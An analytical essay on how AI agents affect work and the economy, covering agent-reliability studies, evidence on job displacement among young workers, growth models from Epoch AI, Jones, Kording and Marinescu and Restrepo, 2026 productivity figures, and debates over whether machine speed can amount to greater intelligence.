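People also stay involved because AI agents are unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks that required browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks in which they could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

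Accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's keynote. The reliability score averages how consistent an agent is, how well it handles changed conditions, and how well its confidence predicts its success. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the other tasks.

An agent with a 70% success rate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and fail every time on the rest, or it might have a 70% chance of success on every task. To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues run each task repeatedly, calculate (2p − 1)² from the share p of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. The first kind of agent is predictable and scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second is erratic and scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16.

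Once a firm knows which tasks the predictable agent can do, it can hand those over without checking each result and leave the others to people. With the erratic agent, it has to check everything. Narayanan's description of the erratic agent as "pretty useless" for deployment is too strong where results are easy to check. Retrying can't raise the predictable agent's success rate above 70%. If the erratic agent's attempts are independent and each has a 70% chance of success, three attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time, and a good automatic test can pick it out.

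Rabanser and colleagues tested models on only two narrow sets of tasks, with one design of agent software for each. Recent models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. Their consistency improved little, though, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that if nobody can predict which tasks a system will get wrong, even a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone. A person reviews an assistant's output before it takes effect, but a fully automated process has no such review, so the firm bears the consequences of every failure.

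### From invention to reorganisation

Even a reliable agent would take time to change how firms work. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages of this change. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers build products that use it, such as coding agents. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Each stage moves at its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest.

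Factory electrification is the standard example. Steam-age factories had one large engine that drove all the machinery through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and kept the rest of the factory as it was, which gained them little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could power machines anywhere in the factory, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. To use that advantage, owners had to redesign factories around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains did not appear in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station.

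A company that gives its programmers AI agents but keeps the same meetings, approvals and release schedule is in the same position as the early factory owners. Narayanan speculates that a full reorganisation might eliminate most software companies, because each business could build its own programs. He expects this stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

Adoption can also look more advanced than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety also slows adoption in fields such as medicine. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant someone already suspected an infection.

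The factory comparison may exaggerate the delay for AI. Factory owners had to replace buildings and heavy machinery, whereas an AI agent runs in a remote data centre and firms can use it through computers they already own. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. But better models alone won't resolve who is liable for a mistake or make a hospital trust a new tool.

### Software engineers, radiologists and translators

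Layoffs are the most visible evidence of replacement but a poor measure of it. In early 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000, and both chief executives cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic, and that an activist investor had been pressing Snap to cut costs. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in all the filings. Companies may not report AI's role accurately, and they have little need for layoffs because they can choose not to replace people who leave.

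Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead compared the total number of American software engineers with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. The number was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than in the estimate. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9% fewer engineers than otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses. Still, the comparison suggests that AI has already replaced some hiring.

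Beginners have done worse than experienced engineers. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment fell 20%. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites findings from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code that listings for beginners fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. Job listings are weaker evidence than payrolls because employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

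The best-known failed prediction of replacement is about radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, according to Narayanan's keynote, radiologists use AI enthusiastically and their number has grown. One reason is that faster, cheaper scan reading increases demand for scans. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that the projected growth doesn't seem to depend on any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI. The growth refutes the prediction that the profession would vanish, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect, since hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without it.

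The evidence on translators conflicts. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. A year later, Narayanan said translators' employment had stayed more or less stable, although machine translation had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier. Each statement could be true of a different group of translators. Many are freelancers, who can lose work or accept lower rates without any employer recording a lost job.

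### Entry-level workers

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew about 10%. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast, there would now be 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start. There are 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

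The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment held steady or rose in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers also rely on what they have learned on the job. This fits the division of software work if beginners mostly execute tasks and senior engineers do more of the deciding and delivering.

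The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In the firms with the longest records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9 points, which was barely significant. The adjustment doesn't show whether graduates are struggling for some other reason or AI is especially good at what graduates learn. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

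Other researchers disagree about both the size and the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises the main results:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
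- Lambert and Schindler found fewer junior hires in exposed jobs, but the spread of remote work could explain the fall.
- Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in the more exposed parts of the US economy, using data up to 2024.

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found no sign that AI is replacing workers. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have reduced the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations. A Yale analysis on 14 October 2026 again found no clear sign of replacement, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

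These results are compatible with job losses among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's ADP sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in the exposed groups. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to less than 1% of all employment, which a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss.

### Automating the rest of the job

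The one-third calculation assumes that people continue to decide and deliver. One objection is that AI is starting to do those tasks too. The table shows that making a third of the work instant makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast, while making 90% of it instant makes the process ten times as fast. With no human steps left, the formula sets no limit. Krueger expects AI to be a highly competitive replacement for most human labour within a few years.

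Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more decisions to AI, but argue that a decision any firm can delegate no longer gives a firm an advantage over its rivals. People will therefore move on to harder decisions, they say, and won't run out of them because software keeps growing more complex. This argument holds only if people make the harder decisions better or more cheaply than machines do. If machines overtake people there too, a firm seeking an advantage will look for a better machine.

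Their other reply is that somebody has to be accountable for software that runs a bank or a hospital, and society can use laws and professional norms to ensure that a human is. For now there are also practical reasons to keep humans involved. In a collection of coding sessions that volunteers shared, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved work. Code from sessions with little human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

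Better agents could improve both figures. Narayanan holds that AI is not reducing the work of delivery, which he says includes testing. But he also argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Many software tests clearly pass or fail, so at least some of that work could probably be automated. Accountability is harder to automate because it depends on whom the law and customers will hold responsible. But one accountable engineer might supervise two agents or two hundred, so the number of engineers a firm needs depends on how much machine work one person can responsibly approve. That amount will rise if agents become more reliable.

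## Do faster and cheaper machines change the economy only gradually?

When a firm automates a task, it usually saves money once. Growth across the whole economy would accelerate only if each round of automation made the next one larger. Researchers disagree about whether cheap machine work could have that effect. Their models differ mainly in their assumptions about what is scarce, and none depends on machines thinking better than people.

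### Why doubling compute can more than double output

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform. A company that doubles its compute for inference can run twice as many copies of a model and get twice as much work done. If it also doubles its compute for training, the model improves and each copy does more. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI expressed both effects in a formula.

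Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it. With the same model, doubling I doubles output, so output equals I times some quantity g(T) that depends only on training:

output = I × g(T)

Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. A small model trained for longer, or on a larger model's answers, needs fewer calculations to give an equally good answer. Or developers can train a model less and let it reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a developer who divides training compute by x can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. If c = 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute.

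If this holds for any x, it holds for x = T. Training compute then shrinks to one unit, inference compute grows to I × T^c, and output is I × T^c × g(1). Since g(1) is a constant,

output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling compute quadruples output, and if c is 0.5, it multiplies output by about 2.8. Returns are increasing in both cases, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

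Human economies also have increasing returns, because more people make more discoveries and everyone can use them. AI has a further advantage, because all copies share the same training. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that anyone who believes in increasing returns for people should believe in them more strongly for AI.

### From increasing returns to accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI makes computer chips. It uses a share q of its chips for training and the rest for inference, and it puts everything it produces into more chips. If K is the number of chips,

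dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first equation is the output formula again, with (1 − q)K chips running inference. The second describes how training compute accumulates. Dividing the first by K gives the growth rate of the chip stock, (1 − q) × T^c. Since T keeps rising, this growth rate rises too, whereas in exponential growth it would stay constant.

Epoch AI's example sets c = 1 and q = ½, and starts both K and T at 1. The equations then give 1.9 chips after one unit of time, 6.3 after two and about 400 after three. Steady growth at the initial rate would have given 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5, so the difference is small at first and then very large. Shortly after the third unit of time, the number of chips in the equations becomes infinite.

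Real chip stocks can't become infinite, so the model has to fail somewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu give several reasons why it would:

- Developers can trade training for inference only within a range, often a few orders of magnitude. This matters less than it seems, because an economy that expands both together can keep the ratio between them within that range.
- Every product needs some minimum of compute. A model can't produce a token with less than about one calculation, and for any task there is a level of training beyond which more doesn't help. Increasing returns therefore last for a limited number of doublings.
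- The formula measures the quantity of work, not its value. If AI produces four times as many translations and the price of a translation halves, their value only doubles.
- The chips in the example never wear out. If a fifth of them failed every year, the growth rate would be 20 percentage points lower, though it would still rise as training improved.

The example also assumes that AI does every job in making a chip, including mining the materials and building the factory. If even one of those jobs still needed people, it could slow down all the others.

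### When people still do part of the research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models that situation for research. Machines do a share γ of the tasks in a project and people do the rest. A machine costs µ and does M units of work, so a unit of machine work costs µ/M. A researcher earns w and does H units, so a unit of human work costs w/H. A laboratory with budget D divides its money between them as well as it can, and its rate of progress is proportional to

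D / [γ(µ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

The number b lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of bottlenecks. When it is close to 1, extra work on one task hardly makes up for a shortage of work on another. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated this strength in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and their result for the median field corresponds to b = ½. However, they compared teams with different people rather than laboratories with different machines.

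M and µ appear in the equation only as a ratio, so a machine that works ten times better has the same effect on progress as one that costs a tenth as much. Better machines have a separate effect only if they can take over tasks that cheaper ones can't do, which would raise γ.

Suppose machines do half the tasks in a laboratory, at $1 per unit of work, while people cost $4 per unit. The laboratory then spends a third of its budget on machines, close to the share of American research spending that does not go on labour. With b = ½, the bottom of the fraction is (½ × √1 + ½ × √4)² = 2.25. If the machines became free, it would fall to (½ × √4)² = 1, so making half the tasks free would speed up research only 2.25 times.

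The table extends the example to cases where AI also takes over tasks from the researchers. Each figure shows how many times faster research becomes.

| Researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Machines cost the same | Machines cost a tenth | Machines are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

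Cheaper machines and wider automation each have little effect alone, but a large effect together. Jones counts a tenfold acceleration as a transformation, because growth rose by a factor of 10 to 20 in the industrial revolution. With these numbers, AI would have to take over about half of the researchers' tasks to reach that threshold, no matter how good or cheap it was. If AI took over 80%, machines about ten times as productive would be enough.

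Most laboratories are further from that point than the table suggests, because much of what they pay for, such as microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, isn't AI. If AI does only half of the machine tasks in the example, making it infinitely productive speeds up research by a factor of just 1.44. Mathematics and software have few such costs, while drug development has many, so Jones expects AI's effect to vary widely between fields.

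There is some historical evidence for strong bottlenecks. Jones notes that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, and that economics has not sped up nearly as much. But the computer took over only one narrow part of an economist's work, which puts it near the top of the table. We can therefore learn little from this example about a machine that could do most of the job.

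Even the small multiples have large effects over time. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, roughly the factor of 1.44, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today instead of about 15 times, though nobody would notice a break in any single year.

### When physical work is the bottleneck

In a Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They divide it into work that someone could do remotely, which they call the intelligence sector, and physical work, which needs a body or a machine in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. AI can take over the intelligence sector, but the economy still needs both kinds of work.

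If P is the output of the physical sector and S the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)S^ρ]^(1/ρ)

τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ depends on how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe. Nobody has measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow 0.6, the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.67.

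Kording and Marinescu's main simulation uses τ = 0.2. If P and S both start at 1, total output is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence work raises output to 4.4, a hundred times as much to 8.7, and a thousand times as much to 10.5. Output never passes 11.2 unless the physical sector grows, however much AI the economy adds. They call this levelling off "intelligence saturation".

An economy eleven times as large would still be a huge change. The exact ceiling means little, because Kording and Marinescu chose τ for illustration. With τ = 0.35, the highest value they try, output levels off at 4.8. A ceiling also doesn't determine how quickly output rises. If AI raised intelligence output tenfold in a decade, the economy in the example would grow by about 16% a year, which is too fast to call gradual. Growth would slow only later, as the physical sector became scarce.

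The length of that slower period would depend on robots and factories. Kording and Marinescu treat the physical sector as nearly stationary compared with AI. American capital inputs grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. AI might speed this up by designing better robots or controlling them more skilfully, which would raise the ceiling. If remote work could easily replace physical work, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, there would be no ceiling.

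The effect on wages also depends on how fast the change happens. When Kording and Marinescu hold the amount of AI fixed and let it take over more and more tasks, wages first rise because output rises, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. When the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off without falling.

### When compute can do all valuable work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy with no such barrier. It assumes that developers eventually learn to use compute to do every valuable kind of work, including physical work by controlling machines, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. The first assumption extends the substitution view to all valuable work, since it requires only that computers can copy what people already do at some finite cost.

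Before that point, compute and people multiply each other's output, and a shortage of people limits what any number of chips can achieve. Afterwards, a worker is worth the compute it would take to replace them. If replacing a translator takes 100 units of compute, employing one frees 100 units for other uses. In the simplest version of the model, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output of one unit of compute. Output has become linear in compute. Once Q is much larger than H, doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the economy.

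Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 10, workers get half. If Q then grows to 990, the economy becomes fifty times as large and workers get 1% of income, although their total pay, A × H, is unchanged. As compute keeps growing, labour's share tends to zero and almost all income goes to the owners of the chips.

Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before the transition. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market would have to pay them at least as much in total. Some workers could still lose heavily, because the argument only covers workers as a group. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy, people in the AI-free zone might no longer be able to afford enough of either to produce what they used to.

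This outcome may be distant. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 calculations per second for all the world's computers together and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. By those figures, the computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, while the world has billions of workers. The comparison is loose, because a program may need far less calculation than a brain to do the same job.

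Even then, people might keep doing some of the work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may never be worth the compute.

Whether the transition is gradual depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the compute it uses, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but firms don't know how to automate a task, they automate it as soon as somebody works out how. Wages for people with the affected skills can then drop suddenly, while people whose skills are still needed may earn large premiums for a while.

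Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research, which raises the growth rate but does not make it explode. His result differs from Epoch AI's because he assumes that compute grows at a given rate, while in Epoch AI's example the economy makes its own chips and reinvests everything. If Restrepo's economy did the same, its growth would accelerate too, because better technology would raise the output of every chip and the extra output would pay for more chips. The two therefore disagree about whether anything outside the economy's control, such as energy or the time it takes to build a chip factory, limits how fast compute can grow.

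### Gains from ordinary computer abilities

AI could have large effects well before it can do all valuable work. In Noahpinion, Smith describes three ways a machine no more intelligent than a person could raise productivity, because it also has a computer's speed, memory and copying ability.

The simplest route is copying. Besides running more agents in more data centres, people could build robots, which cheaper batteries have made more practical. A robot's mind, unlike a human worker's, can be separate from its body, so a robot the size of an ant can take instructions from a data centre the size of a football field. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, robots would raise the physical ceiling, so this route matters most if robots get cheaper faster than they have so far.

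Smith's next example is unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread across the workforce. Refiners of rare earth metals in China have built up a similar advantage over four decades. Smith suggests that other firms could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and use AI to look for small improvements to test.

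Using AI to spread existing techniques would help lagging firms catch up, but that gain ends once they do, and leading firms may invest less in techniques that others can soon match. Lasting growth would have to come from finding new techniques faster. Smith imagines firms improving their production processes five times as quickly as today. But each change still needs a trial on a real production line, and AI can't shorten the time a chemical reaction takes.

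The last route is the most speculative. Linguists tried for decades to state the rules of human language and made little progress, while language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating them. Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns that are too complex for people to put into words but reliable enough to use. He wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air follow such laws too, in which case machines could control systems that people can't explain.

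Smith presents all three as gains that don't depend on superior intelligence, but cloud laws fit the substitution view badly because he expects them to lead to discoveries that even the largest groups of the smartest people couldn't make. Such discoveries would be expected under the qualitative view, whether the machine makes them by thinking more deeply or by holding more data in memory.

### Productivity in 2026

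American productivity growth has picked up, but it is nowhere near explosive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are noisy, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

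AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity since 2019. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The researchers did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, and they expect larger effects as more data centres open and firms learn to use the technology.

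The gains are clearer in the industries closest to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector's productivity has long grown faster than the rest of the economy's, but its average growth since 2010 was only 7.7%.

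The information sector employs 1.8% of American employees, but the bank's figures imply that each produces about four times the average. The sector therefore accounts for around 7% of output, and its surge added roughly one percentage point to national productivity growth, about 0.4 points more than in a typical year. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Kording and Marinescu's model would predict this pattern of rapid gains in remote work and none in physical work, but the same pattern would appear if factories were slower to adopt AI. It is not yet clear whether physical work is a lasting bottleneck or its gains are only delayed.

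Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline matches the direction Restrepo predicted, but the share had been falling since long before generative AI, and workers still receive more than half of output. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre supplies have become more expensive because demand exceeds what manufacturers can produce. In Restrepo's model, scarce compute leads to the smoother of two possible transitions, so these prices suggest that this one is under way.

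None of these figures tests Epoch AI's growth model, which applies only once AI can make chips with little human help. Even then, early data might not distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. In Epoch AI's example, accelerating growth was only slightly ahead of steady growth after one unit of time, but almost ninety times as far along after three.

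## Can speed and numbers add up to a better mind?

### The fast dog

Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of such a life would "add up to any human insight", and clearly thought it wouldn't. If speed can't make a dog think like a person, it may not make a human-level machine think better than a person either. That would support the last premise of the substitution view, that fast, cheap machines don't lead to a higher kind of intelligence.

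In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argued that machine intelligence need not rapidly outgrow ours. He wrote that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. In an extract from his later book *2062* on Scroll.in, he adds that it would still lack complex language. People become intelligent through years of experience, in which they learn to apply old ideas to new situations, and a higher clock speed doesn't supply that experience. Walsh still expected, in 2016, that machines would surpass us within 30 or 40 years.

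The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has run the experiment. A dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so with thousands of years of training it might learn to play decent chess. Yampolskiy compares it to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. The comparison also supports Walsh's argument, because somebody would still have to write the speech software for the faster chip. Yampolskiy concedes that language may depend on brain structures that dogs largely lack, though he doubts that brains are so specialised.

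Developers can partly test this with language models by giving the same model much more time or many more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will almost certainly solve it within a thousand, but one that solves it once in a billion tries has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in the same thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which extra computing mostly repeats failures when a model is too weak, helps a great deal when correct reasoning is just within reach, and adds little when the model already solves most problems.

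Within that middle range, quantity can replace some quality. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), eight attempts by a smaller coding model could match or beat one attempt by a larger one, at lower cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave leading models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, and repeated attempts raised scores on every test. Walsh's claim that speed alone does not bring intelligence may well be right about the dog, but these results show that it is too strong for a mind that is already close to a solution.

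The dog example also supports the opposing view. If no speed-up would teach a dog chess, people must be better than dogs in some way other than speed, and nothing in the example suggests that such differences stop at the human level. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions more powerful mental representations as one way an AI could surpass people in quality. Anyone who uses the example to argue that speed isn't enough therefore needs a separate reason to think that no mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's.

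### The universality argument

One such reason comes from the theory of computation.

1. Everything an AI model does is a computation, a sequence of simple steps that follow exact rules.
2. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out any such sequence.
3. So a machine differs from a person only in speed and memory.

Dogs can't follow written instructions, so on this argument the human level is a real threshold, and there is no higher one.

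The second step is closely related to the Church-Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the 1930s. It concerns "effective" methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps and require no insight from the person who carries them out with paper and pencil. The thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can carry out every effective method. The universality argument depends only on the converse, which is easier to establish because a program is itself a list of instructions that a person can follow. Before electronic machines, thousands of people were employed as "computers" to do this kind of work.

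The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim, which covers understanding as well as calculation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes Deutsch's earlier reply to him. Deutsch answers that computers can supply any speed and memory we lack, as pencil and paper always have. If we lacked something that no such aid could supply, he argues, part of the world couldn't be explained at all, and he considers that an appeal to the supernatural.

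A third possibility is that a theory might have a good explanation that makes sense only to someone who can hold a thousand ideas in mind at once. A person could write the ideas down but could still take in only a few at a time. Deutsch would answer that people could enlarge their brains, since he expects them to use the same technology as the machines. That may be possible one day, but a machine could still exceed every person now alive.

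In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults lacked basic skills such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, they lack the right software rather than the right hardware. He also guessed that an ape could have a human intellect if somebody rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

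If so, the difference between the dog and the person is mainly in the program, and showing that human hardware is universal does not show that the human program is the best one. A home computer from the 1980s, with enough extra memory, could run any AI model of 2026 very slowly, but nobody would conclude that the computer was already as intelligent as the model. To rule out better programs, Deutsch also needs his idea that the ability to create explanations has no higher levels, so that anyone who has it can explain anything. He offers part of this idea as a guess, namely that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person.

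### Six thousand years per token

The second step of the argument is to allow unlimited time. Consider a model that uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 200 billion operations per token. A person who did one operation a second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token, and more than six million years for an answer of a thousand tokens.

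If all eight billion people worked at that rate and never had to wait for each other, they could produce a token every 25 seconds and the whole answer in seven hours. But the model computes in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before, so people would spend most of their time passing numbers around. Even if they made only one mistake per million operations, there would be 200,000 errors in the calculation of each token.

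In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that some differences of quantity are so vast that we have to treat them as differences of quality. He compares reading one 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. The second task takes no extra skill, but no one could finish it. This is why the qualitative view is about what people could do in practice rather than in principle, which rules out tasks that would take them millennia.

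Even a person who finished the calculation might not understand the result. The philosopher John Searle made this point with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch says that in kindergarten he could have learned every symbol manipulation that Boolean logic requires, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a step he could not have worked it out again. An effective method is by definition one that a person can follow without insight, so following it is no evidence of insight.

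One reply is that the man, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Perhaps they do, but then the intelligence comes from the rulebook, and the man only does the labour. The reply doesn't help Deutsch, who claims that people themselves can understand.

Searle's room also has a practical problem. If the rulebook simply listed a reply to every possible conversation, it would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that no person could search it fast enough to seem like a speaker. Aaronson calculates that a table covering every conversation long enough to judge somebody by would not fit in the observable universe. A model with a few hundred billion parameters fits in a data centre. The table, if it could exist, would also compute the replies, so the model is remarkable for how few resources it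 needs.

### Speed and method

A puzzle shows how much the method matters. A panel has 100 switches and 100 lamps, and each switch controls a particular set of lamps, turning lit ones off and dark ones on. The task is to find a combination of switches that turns every lamp off, if one exists. Pressing a switch twice has no effect and the order doesn't matter, so there are 2^100 combinations, about a million trillion trillion.

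A computer that tests a billion combinations a second would need 40 trillion years to try every on-off setting of 100 switches by brute force. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so a million-fold speed-up (about 2^20) handles only 20 more switches in the same time.

The better method is to write an equation for each lamp, listing the switches that affect it. The solver then uses each equation in turn to eliminate one switch from all the others. With n switches, this takes at most roughly n³ simple steps. The table compares the computer, at a billion steps a second, with a person doing one step a second without a break.

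| Switches | Computer, trying every combination | Person, using elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A thousandth of a second | 2 hours |
| 50 | 13 days | 35 hours |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 4 days |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 12 days |

The person wins at 50 switches and above despite being a billion times slower. Two minds that run at the same speed can therefore differ greatly in what they can solve. The third step of the universality argument leaves this out by treating everything apart from memory as speed. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, such as n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n.

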